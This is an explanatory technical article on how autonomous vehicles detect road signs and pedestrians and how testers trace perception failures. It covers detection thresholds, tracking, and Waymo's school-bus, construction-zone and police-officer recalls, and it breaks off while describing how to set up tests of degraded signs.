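# Testing autonomous vehicles for perception failures on degraded road signs and patterned clothing

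## How a vehicle reads signs and detects people

Modern cars use cameras and neural networks to find road signs, pedestrians and other road users. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training on large collections of labelled images. Some cars use the network's output only to show the current speed limit on the dashboard, while others use it to carry passengers through city traffic without a driver. In either kind, the network can miss a faded sign or a person standing in plain view. Anyone who tests for these failures needs to know how the car processes camera images and acts on the results.

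### Driver assistance and automated driving

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds road signs in camera images and identifies their type. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a camera near the inside mirror scans the road ahead and the car shows the sign to the driver on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision with a person. Both systems assist a human driver, who can disregard a wrong sign on the dashboard if the real one is visible. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least within set conditions, so there is no driver to catch a misread sign.

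SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5. Sign displays and emergency braking are level 0 because they only warn the driver or intervene briefly. A level 1 system continuously controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road. Systems at level 3 and above count as automated driving systems (ADS). A level 3 system still needs a person who can take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need one within its set conditions, such as a certain city in certain weather, and a level 5 system would have no such limits.

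Robotaxis are level 4. Alphabet's Waymo is the largest American operator. Tesla opened public rides in Dallas in November 2026, after Austin, in a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports 3.3 million autonomous miles for Tesla's robotaxi service and more than 271 million for Waymo.

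### The camera image and retroreflection

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 30 km/h. A stop sign stands on the right, and a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The car's camera records perhaps 30 images a second, each a grid of pixels with values for red, green and blue. The vision software has to identify the sign and the person from those values alone, and distance, motion blur, glare or a wet lens can all degrade the image.

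At night, the image also depends on how surfaces reflect headlamp light. A painted wall scatters it in all directions, so little comes back to the car. Sign faces and the silver strips on safety clothing are retroreflective, meaning they return light towards its source. Some of these materials contain tiny glass beads that focus incoming light onto a reflective backing, which returns it along nearly the same path. Others contain prisms shaped like the inner corner of a box, where light bounces off three faces at right angles to one another and goes back the way it came. A driver's eyes and a windscreen camera are close to the headlamps, as seen from the sign, so they receive much of the returned light.

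Retroreflection depends on headlamps. By day a retroreflective strip looks plain grey, and the fluorescent yellow or orange cloth around it makes a road worker conspicuous. The reflective layer can also wear out separately from the ink, so a sign that looks sound by day may be nearly dark at night. At night, the strips on a person can appear as bright bands on a dark figure, unlike pedestrians in ordinary daytime photographs. These materials can also affect lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, because a strong return from a sign can distort the measured shape of the scene around it. Waymo (2026) lists avoiding that distortion among the reasons for its latest lidar redesign.

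### What the detector outputs

The image goes to an object detector, a neural network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class such as "stop sign" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector often puts several overlapping boxes around the same object, and a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score. The software then discards every box with a score at or below a set threshold. Some sign readers divide the job between networks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system for a small in-car computer in which one network finds regions that look like signs and another sorts each region into one of 41 types.

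In this example, which uses invented scores, the threshold is 0.5. A clean stop sign scores 0.83, and the car registers it. After years of sun have faded the red, the same sign scores 0.41 from the same distance. The detector still responds to it, but the software drops the box, so the rest of the vehicle's systems receive no record of the sign. The pedestrian scores 0.77, so the software keeps that box.

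### What training teaches the network

Training explains why slight fading might impair detection so much. A program compares the network's output with boxes that people have drawn by hand, adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Nothing in this procedure teaches the network what a stop sign is for. In most photographs of stop signs, the octagon, the red, the white letters, the pole and the street corner appear together, so the network can end up depending on any mixture of them. If it depends heavily on the red, it may miss a faded sign that a person could still recognize by reading the word.

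*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested some of these features separately. The researchers used an image generator to draw stop signs with one feature missing, then showed the pictures to 100 people and ran TSR software on them. Without the text, people recognised a stop sign 19% of the time, while the software still reported one in 82% of images. The software's rate was 69% without the red colour and 62% without the octagonal shape. These rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary street signs, because the generator was steered towards images that the software would accept and each condition had only three designs. The ranking is more useful, and suggests that software relies on colour and shape more than people do, who rely on the word. Fading would then be a worse problem for the software than for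 people.

Texture is a more disputed cue. In an influential experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and the networks mostly went by the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time. An older network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Human viewers kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and the same network design kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe. Those pictures showed everyday objects, but *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which included street scenes, also found that neither shape nor texture clearly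 dominated what networks learned. Texture alone is therefore a poor explanation of why a patterned coat might hide its wearer. The pattern may do as much harm by breaking up the local outlines of arms and shoulders.

*ContextShift* (2026) notes that detectors often rely on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. A network trained mostly on images of upright pedestrians on pavements may therefore give a lower score to someone crouching beside a van, though the difference would hardly affect a human observer.

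### Three kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A missed detection is a real sign or person that the system does not report, such as the faded stop sign. A misclassification is an object that the system detects but puts in the wrong class. A false detection is a report of a sign or person that is not there. Some misclassifications matter much more than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts a 20 speed limit read as 70, which could make a car speed up, with a school-crossing sign read as a cycle-crossing sign, which is still a warning.

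To count these errors, testers need a rule for deciding when a detector's box matches a hand-drawn one. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule, under which two boxes match if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Testers who use different rules or thresholds can report different miss rates for the same detector.

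Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would let the car detect the faded stop sign. It would also let through everything else that scores between 0.4 and 0.5, perhaps a red shop sign at 0.44 and a reflection of the pedestrian in a window at 0.46. The car would then have two false detections instead of one missed sign, and if it brakes hard for a reflection, it may get hit from behind. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but can make the car miss more real objects. If the network reads a 20 sign as a 70 with a score of 0.62, a threshold of 0.7 removes the misclassification, but the car then misses the sign altogether.

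On real images, lowering a detector's threshold to miss fewer objects can produce many false detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, took a standard detector and aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects in dashcam images. With the threshold they had set on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Thresholds low enough to meet the target at night produced 43–117 false detections per image.

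They propose choosing the threshold by naming a price. Let λ be the number of false detections one would accept to avoid one miss, and let p be the probability that a given box contains a real object. Dropping the box costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p, so keeping it is the better choice when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

A threshold of 0.5 then corresponds to λ = 1, where missing a stop sign is exactly as bad as detecting one that isn't there. Someone willing to accept nine false detections to avoid one miss would set the threshold at 0.1. The rule requires a true probability, which a raw confidence score is not, because the share of boxes scoring 0.41 that contain a real object may be well above or below 41%, and darkness may shift it. The method therefore estimates p separately from the detector's other outputs.

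### Tracking over frames

A car captures many images of the same sign as it approaches. A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into one object with a position and, for a pedestrian, a velocity. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's position in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with the new detection. Tracking can keep an object in place through a frame or two in which the detector misses it, and can discard a false detection that appears in only one frame.

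The system of Mishra and colleagues also stores the last five classifications of each sign. Once one label appears often enough and with enough confidence, the software locks it and replaces it only if another label appears repeatedly with clearly higher confidence. This raised accuracy on video from about 65% to 75%, but a sign that is mislabeled at first may keep the wrong label until the car passes it. For the faded stop sign, tracking helps if the score climbs from 0.41 to 0.53 as the car gets closer. If the score stays at 0.41, more frames don't help, because even trackers that use low-scoring boxes generally use them to continue a track, not to start one.

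Sign readers do worse on video than on the still images researchers usually test them on. Mishra and colleagues ran three published sign readers on night-time stills from India and on the recordings the stills came from. The three scored 90 to 94 on the stills and about 60 to 70 on the video in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that sums up correct and false detections across all thresholds. The people who assembled the stills had discarded frames with severe glare or blur, which a moving car cannot do.

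All these are frame-level results, meaning the network's outputs for single images. Vehicle-level results are what the complete vehicle displays or does, and they can differ a good deal from frame-level results. For example, some vehicles remember a detected sign until they have passed its position (spatial memorization).

### Maps, radar and lidar

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. Waymo's co-chief executive criticised this choice in a speech, as Prior (2026) reports in *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's (NASDAQ: TSLA) Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach*. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Waymo (2024). Lidar builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, by day or night. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and keeps working in weather that obscures a camera's view. Waymo also matches live sensor data against detailed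 maps to locate the vehicle exactly, as Automotive Dive reports.

Engineers combine the sensors in different ways. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a tracker merges the results. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes such a system for racing cars. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that relies mainly on lidar. The laser returns feed a detector for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and also fill in a grid of free and blocked space, which can show an obstacle even if no network has classified it. Waymo fuses camera, lidar and radar data inside a single network.

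Lidar and radar help much more with detecting pedestrians than with reading stop signs. A person in a confusing coat still reflects laser pulses and radio waves. A sign reflects them too, but as a flat plate on a pole, and its meaning is in the printed face. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that cameras remain the main sensor for signs, with lidar and radar mostly adding geometry or robustness. The main second source of information about a sign is the map, provided that it includes the sign and the sign hasn't been moved since it was recorded. Other knowledge of the road can help the vehicle reject implausible detections. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021) gives the example of a stop sign that appears on a motorway just after a 120 limit, where the car should not brake.

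### From detection to braking

The planning software takes the tracked objects, forecasts of their movement and the rules in force, and works out a path and a speed. For the stop sign it has to establish whether the sign applies to its lane and where to stop. For the pedestrian it has to forecast whether the two paths will cross, and it has little time. Feifel and colleagues calculated the distance that emergency braking needs as

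d = v²/(2μg) + v·t + 2 m + 4 m,

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, g the acceleration of gravity and t the processing time. The 2 metres are a margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. At 30 km/h, with 0.4 seconds of processing and a slippery road (μ = 0.3), the terms round up to 12 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 22 metres. A person 1.7 metres tall is then about 190 pixels high in the camera images that they used.

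At 60 km/h the same formula gives 61 metres. At that distance, the person is roughly 70 pixels tall in the image, and a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is about 30 pixels wide. Any test result should therefore include the detection distance. A system that first detects the pedestrian at 15 metres has failed even at the lower speed, but a test that records only whether it ever detected the person would count this as a success.

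### Where vision-language models come in

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text together, which can describe a scene or answer questions about it. In driving, VLMs mostly supplement the fast detectors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using the network that fuses the sensor data for quick reactions and a VLM built with Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the VLM can signal the car to turn round or take another route even if the next lane is clear. The sensor network and the VLM both feed a decoder that plans the car's path, and a separate onboard layer checks the plan. The full-size models are too big to run in the car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

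Researchers also apply VLMs directly to signs. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that match a sign against written descriptions of traffic rules, an approach meant to handle foreign designs and sign types absent from the training images. More radical designs replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns images into driving actions. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a rapid shift toward such models and lists the carmaker Xiaomi among the companies making it.

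The system's design determines what a tester can inspect. Waymo's network still produces an explicit list of objects along with its internal signals. A model that outputs only a steering and braking plan may never produce a detection such as "stop sign, 0.41", so the tester would have to infer from the car's behaviour whether it detected the sign.

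## Finding out whether perception caused a failure

A car that drives past a stop sign without stopping may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and failed to stop for some other reason, such as a wrong prediction about another car or bad advice from a remote operator. These failures can look identical on video, but they need different repairs. More training images of stop signs won't help if the planning software already had the sign on its list of objects.

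To find out whether perception caused a failure, a tester follows the object through the system in the order the data flows and checks whether the information about it was still correct at each stage. The car's logs record what each part of the software produced at the time. In a replay, an engineer runs the recorded sensor data through the same software, often with one thing changed.

### Six questions, in order

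| Question | What to look for in the logs | Replay or reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors have a view of the object? | Raw camera, lidar and radar recordings | Mark the object by hand in every frame, and rebuild the lines of sight in a 3D model of the scene |
| Did the detector report it? | All boxes and scores, including those below the threshold | Rerun the frames with a lower threshold |
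| Did it get the right class? | Scores for each class, and the state of any lights or signals | Compare the output with hand-labelled frames, then rerun with the correct class |
| Did the tracker keep it? | The track's number, position and age in each frame | Fill the gap in the track and rerun the later stages |
| Did the software give it the right meaning? | Lane assignments, rules in force, predictions about other road users, messages from remote staff | Replace the wrong rule, prediction or message and rerun the planner |
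| Did the car act on it? | The paths considered, the cost of each, and the brake commands | Give the planner a fully correct scene and see whether it stops |

The first four questions are about perception. The last two are about what the software did with its picture of the road.

The first question is whether the sensors could see the object, because a network can't detect something they never recorded. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact. If that is right, the detector could have done little more. The National Highway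 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, still opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, which depends more on its choice of speed than on detection.

Answering the second question requires the detector's raw output as well as the final list of objects. The faded stop sign from the earlier example would be missing from the list, and only the raw output would show how close its score came to the threshold. The log should also give the distance at which the first box passed the threshold. Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 seems to be a case of simple missed detection. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, the software sometimes failed to detect thin objects such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed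 crashes.

A correct classification can include an object's state as well as its type. A car may pass a school bus that has its lights off, but must stop for the same bus when its red lights are flashing. The log therefore has to record how the software classified both the bus and its lights. A single frame can capture a flashing light while it is off, so the tester has to check several consecutive frames.

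The software can detect an object correctly and steadily but still misinterpret it. A real stop sign may apply only to a side road, and a stop sign printed on a T-shirt doesn't apply to any driver. Prediction also belongs at this stage, because how the software interprets a stationary bus depends partly on whether it expects the bus to pull away.

The sixth question identifies failures in which the car had the right information but took the wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fairly clear example, in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". A better water detector would not have fixed this, because the car had already detected the possible flooding.

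A fault found at one stage may not have caused the manoeuvre. To check, an engineer corrects the fault in the recording and reruns every later stage. For example, if the detector missed a stop sign and the car drove on, the engineer inserts the sign into the list of objects at the distance where a working detector would have reported it. If the car stops in the replay, the missed detection is enough to explain the failure. If it still drives on, a later stage also has a fault, and fixing the detector alone would not have prevented the failure.

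Replay must use the software version that was in the car, and it should reproduce the original behaviour before investigators change anything. It becomes less reliable once the replayed car departs from its recorded path. If the replayed car brakes where the real one did not, the recorded images no longer match its position, and a simulator has to generate new ones. Other road users would also have reacted differently. The decision under investigation usually comes before the car leaves that path.

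A single network that turns images directly into steering and braking may have no list of objects to correct. If there is no such list, the tester can only edit the images, for instance by painting out the stop sign, and see whether the planned path changes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about stopped school buses, illustrates what an investigator needs. NHTSA asks for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, alongside synchronized drawings of the car's planned paths and the software's predictions of other road users' movements. Where this doesn't explain the car's behaviour, Waymo must add views of perception and planning. NHTSA also asks for video of any remote assistance, the exact software version, and the results of any simulations. Outsiders have almost none of these records, which would answer most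 of the questions in the table.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. When a stopped bus uses these to let children on or off, other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

The case that first drew NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away down the left side, past the extended stop arm. Waymo said that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in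 Austin* (TechCrunch, December 2025). This is plausible for the stop arm, which was on the far side of the bus. The car had obviously detected the bus, since it steered around it, so on Waymo's account the failure began with its view of the signals. That doesn't fully excuse the software, because a human driver who saw children leaving a stationary school bus would assume that the signals were on.

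Waymo gave a different explanation when it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. Its account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had long included features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car already yielding to a school bus could wrongly determine that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

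In terms of the six questions, the car failed first on meaning and then on action. It had to register the bus, and presumably its signals, to yield at all. Waymo's remedy fits this reading. The software now prioritizes staying put for an active school bus over clearing the way for it, so a wrong prediction about the bus should do no harm.

The recall explains one reason Waymo's cars passed school buses, but there may well be others. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the new prediction method cannot explain any that happened before the August release. In Austin, the school district's transport director said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all, according to School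 Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Stopping and then leaving fits the recall's account, but a car that never slows down may have missed the bus or its signals.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. The best-documented one happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The morning was clear and dry, and the road had two lanes each way. The bus was loading children with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance,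 the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

The agent's wrong answer was a human error, but it leaves the third question open. If the car sent the prompt because its network was unsure about the lights, perception contributed, since a confident and correct reading would have made the question unnecessary. If Waymo's software sends such a prompt as a routine check before passing any bus, the network may have classified the lights correctly. The network's scores for the lights in the seconds before the prompt, together with the rule that triggers the prompt, would show which explanation is right. Replaying the incident with the answer changed to "Yes" would show whether the car would then have stayed where it was. It would also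 be useful to know what the agent could see, because a poor video feed would be another kind of failure.

*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This is a small hint that the company was looking at perception. Engineers might want such data because their network misreads some lights, or just to rule that out.

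The evidence therefore doesn't justify calling the school-bus cases a perception problem, though some commentators did. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* presented them as a sign of "persistent challenges in AI-driven perception systems", although Waymo had already attributed them to prediction and priorities in its recall filing.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will also try to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's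 *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. There is no finding yet on those causes.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this may not mean that the fix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo replaced it, and almost a year then passed before the query. If, hypothetically, there were ten incidents in the first two months and twelve in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had dropped by 80%. Calculating a real rate requires the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered, which NHTSA has asked Waymo to supply. The agency's summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

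The later incidents may also have other causes. Nothing in the preliminary account of the January case suggests that the car moved off to avoid impeding the bus, so the recall remedy could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented that incident.

### Construction zones and a hidden police officer

Waymo's recall of June 2026 is the better example of a perception failure, or at least a partial one. It covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, linked by "and/or": the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognize the construction zone. This wording appears in both the 17 June version and Waymo's 2 July amendment, which NHTSA also published. Because of the "and/or", a tester cannot tell from the filing which cause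 applied to each incident.

The filing is more specific about the incidents in Phoenix, Arizona, where six cars on 11 and 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into construction zones that the road authorities had planned in advance. This is the most direct evidence in any of these filings that a failure to read signs led to a bad manoeuvre, but it doesn't show which stage of the system failed. The detector may have missed the signs or misclassified them, or the software may have read them and not applied them to the ramp.

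On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. If they hit none of the cones, they had presumably detected them individually. The software may have failed to recognize that a row of cones closes a lane, or it may have recognized the closure and treated some other hazard as more urgent. A passenger from one incident that month told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up. His account shows that a person could see the construction zone, but it is consistent with either explanation.

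As a remedy, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which limits the harm if recognition is late or uncertain. Separate operational changes help identify planned closures in advance, so a car depends less on reading the sign at the ramp.

Every driverless Waymo vehicle had the new software by 29 June, but closed lanes remained a problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its motorways, and the company filed another recall on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the behaviour to unusual circumstances and is still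 working on a remedy. Neither report gives a technical cause, so the recall is further evidence that the cars handle closures badly, but it doesn't show whether perception is to blame.

A second recall, filed the same day, is more informative. It concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and follows a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' summary of the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle.

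Here the car had evidently detected the officer and understood the signal, so the failure lies at the fourth question or the fifth. The tracker may have dropped the officer when traffic hid him, and the order with him, or the software may have kept the track but not treated the order as still in force. A replay could separate these possibilities. The engineer would first remove the crossing vehicles to confirm that the car waits when the officer stays in view, then put them back and manually maintain the officer's track. If the car still rolled forward, the tracker would not be the problem, or not the only one. This recall is some evidence that perception failed to retain information while the officer was hidden, but it would be wrong to cite it as a case of a network misreading a person.

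The car's first crash report would not have helped much in finding the cause. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces what is probably Waymo's report of the same crash, though the published copy omits the day. It places the collision in Austin at 8 mph. The car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic and, "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". The narrative does not mention that the officer was hidden. A reader in May could just as easily have concluded that the car never detected the officer or that it misunderstood the signal.

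### What outsiders can establish without the logs

Austin's school district has unusually good outside evidence, because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The video can show that the stop arm was out, the weather was clear and the car had an open view. It can also rule out some explanations. If a car stops for a bus and moves off half a minute later, it didn't simply fail to detect the bus. But the video can't show whether the network classified the lights as flashing, how the software predicted the bus would move, or whether a remote agent was involved. Before the NTSB published its account, the January pass would have looked much like the ones Waymo had attributed to the prediction fault.

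A tester who controls the bus can learn more than someone who only films it. The tester can repeat the same approach many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the lights, the stop arm or the angle from which the car arrives. If the car always stops when it approaches from the front and always fails to stop when it approaches from the side, there is good reason to suspect visibility. This evidence is still indirect, because the car may stop for the wrong reason or with remote help that the tester doesn't know about. A few hours of trials also leave much untested. In December 2025 the Austin school district gave Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

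Even two public records can be impossible to match. In its recall filing, Waymo dates the first known case of the prediction fault to 22 September 2025, the same date as the Atlanta incident. Waymo reports that the car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on. It gives no location and says it found the event through its own monitoring, but NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and described a car that stopped. These may be one event or two. If they are one, Waymo has given both a blocked view and a faulty prediction as reasons for the same manoeuvre, and only a replay could establish how much each contributed.

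A tester without access to the logs should therefore record what the car did and under what conditions, without assigning a cause. Federal investigators are in a better position because NHTSA can fine a company that doesn't answer its questions, but much of what it receives stays confidential. The NTSB intends to determine a probable cause for the Austin incidents. Its investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so it may not finish until early 2027.

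## Testing recognition of faded, dirty, hidden and distant signs

A tester can choose a sign, make it harder to see in one controlled way, and record the point at which the software stops reading it correctly. This is usually quicker than waiting for a car to miss a sign in traffic. Signs in poor condition are common enough to justify the work. *A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, by Magnussen, Le and colleagues, cites a Utah study that found damage on almost 7% of 97,314 signs. At least 22% of this damage was deliberate, and deliberately altered signs need separate tests. Most of the rest presumably came from weather, age and accidents.

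### What each condition removes from the image

Fading removes colour, and with it much of the contrast between the sign and its background. Software relies heavily on colour and shape, so the usual error is a missed detection. On an old speed-limit sign, the black digits may still be sharp while the red ring has turned a pale pink that hardly stands out against an overcast sky. If the symbol itself has faded, the detector may find the sign but misclassify it. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2026), in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, note that fading and loss of retroreflectivity generally occur together. A test that only lightens the colours in daytime photographs therefore leaves out the loss of brightness at night.

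Dirt hides patches of a sign's face but often leaves the outline intact, so the detector tends to find the sign and misread it. A splash of mud that closes the left side of the 3 makes a 30 limit look like an 80. Cracks, scratches and peeling film can also add lines to the sign, and Magnussen and colleagues warn that a classifier can mistake these for real features.

Bending and twisting change a sign's apparent shape. A round sign that has turned on its post looks like an ellipse with narrowed digits. Mild distortion mostly leads to misclassification, while a badly folded plate may no longer resemble a sign, so the detector misses it. A bent sign can also be too dim at night because parts of its face no longer point towards the headlamps.

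Leaves and branches hide parts of a sign, and the error depends on which parts. The detector may miss the sign if its border is hidden, or report a 120 limit as 20 with high confidence if only the first digit is hidden. The hidden part also changes as the car approaches, so a sign can be readable at 50 metres and covered at 30.

Glare and darkness both reduce contrast. When the sun is low behind a sign, the face is in shadow and the image shows little more than a silhouette. When sunlight or headlamps reflect strongly off the face, the pixels reach their maximum value and the print disappears. In the dark, the camera collects less light, so random sensor noise is more visible, and a longer exposure adds motion blur. The software will most likely miss the sign, but it may also misclassify one if the outline is visible and the print is not. Fog also reduces contrast, and the effect increases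 with distance.

Blur from poor focus or movement reduces "spatial detail and edge information", according to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026). It removes small details before large ones. On a moderately blurred speed-limit sign, the red ring is still visible but the digits run together, so the software may confuse one limit with another. Heavy blur also removes the ring, so the software misses the sign.

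Distance also removes detail, because the sign covers fewer pixels. On a speed-limit sign 30 pixels wide, each digit may be about eight pixels across and its strokes only one or two. As the car approaches, it typically misses the sign at first, then detects it but may misread the number, and finally reads it correctly. The test has to record the distance at which each change happens.

### From a weaker image to the wrong class

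A classifier computes a raw score for each class. It usually converts these into confidence scores with the softmax formula,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)],

where zᵢ is the raw score of class i and n is the number of classes. The resulting scores lie between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean 30 sign gets raw scores of 4.0 for "30", 2.0 for "80" and 0 for "no overtaking". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the correct class gets 54.6/63.0, or 87%. Fading lowers the score for "30" to 2.2 and raises that for "80" to 2.4. The exponentials become 9.0, 11.0 and 1, so "80" now gets 52% and "30" gets 43%.

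The predicted probabilities of two classes relative to each other depend only on the difference between their raw scores. A lead of 2.0 makes one class 7.4 times as probable as the other, while a lead of 0.2 makes it only 1.2 times as probable. Signs that look alike start with a smaller gap between their scores, so a classifier misreads a 30 sign as an 80 more easily than as a no-overtaking sign.

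The wrong sign's score of 52% passes a threshold of 50% but not 60%, so the same fading can be recorded as a misclassification or a missed detection. Testers can recognize the common cause only if they save the score for every class.

Softmax also has no separate output to indicate that a sign is unreadable. If mud brought all three raw scores down to 0, each class would get 33%. But if some accidental feature of the mud left one score at 3.0 and the other two at 0, that class would get 91%. Some detectors score each class independently, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, but the wrong class can still get a high score.

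### Setting up the test

The tester first lists the conditions found on the roads where the system will operate, with several severity levels for each. Zhang and colleagues provide a useful starting list, which groups changes under legibility, colour, surface and shape, and surroundings, and defines slight, moderate and severe versions of each. For surroundings, a light shadow is slight, branches over the edge of the sign are moderate, and dense vegetation across its face is severe. One change often belongs under several headings, as when leaves cover a sign and also make its text less legible, so Zhang and colleagues had to correct their labels by hand.

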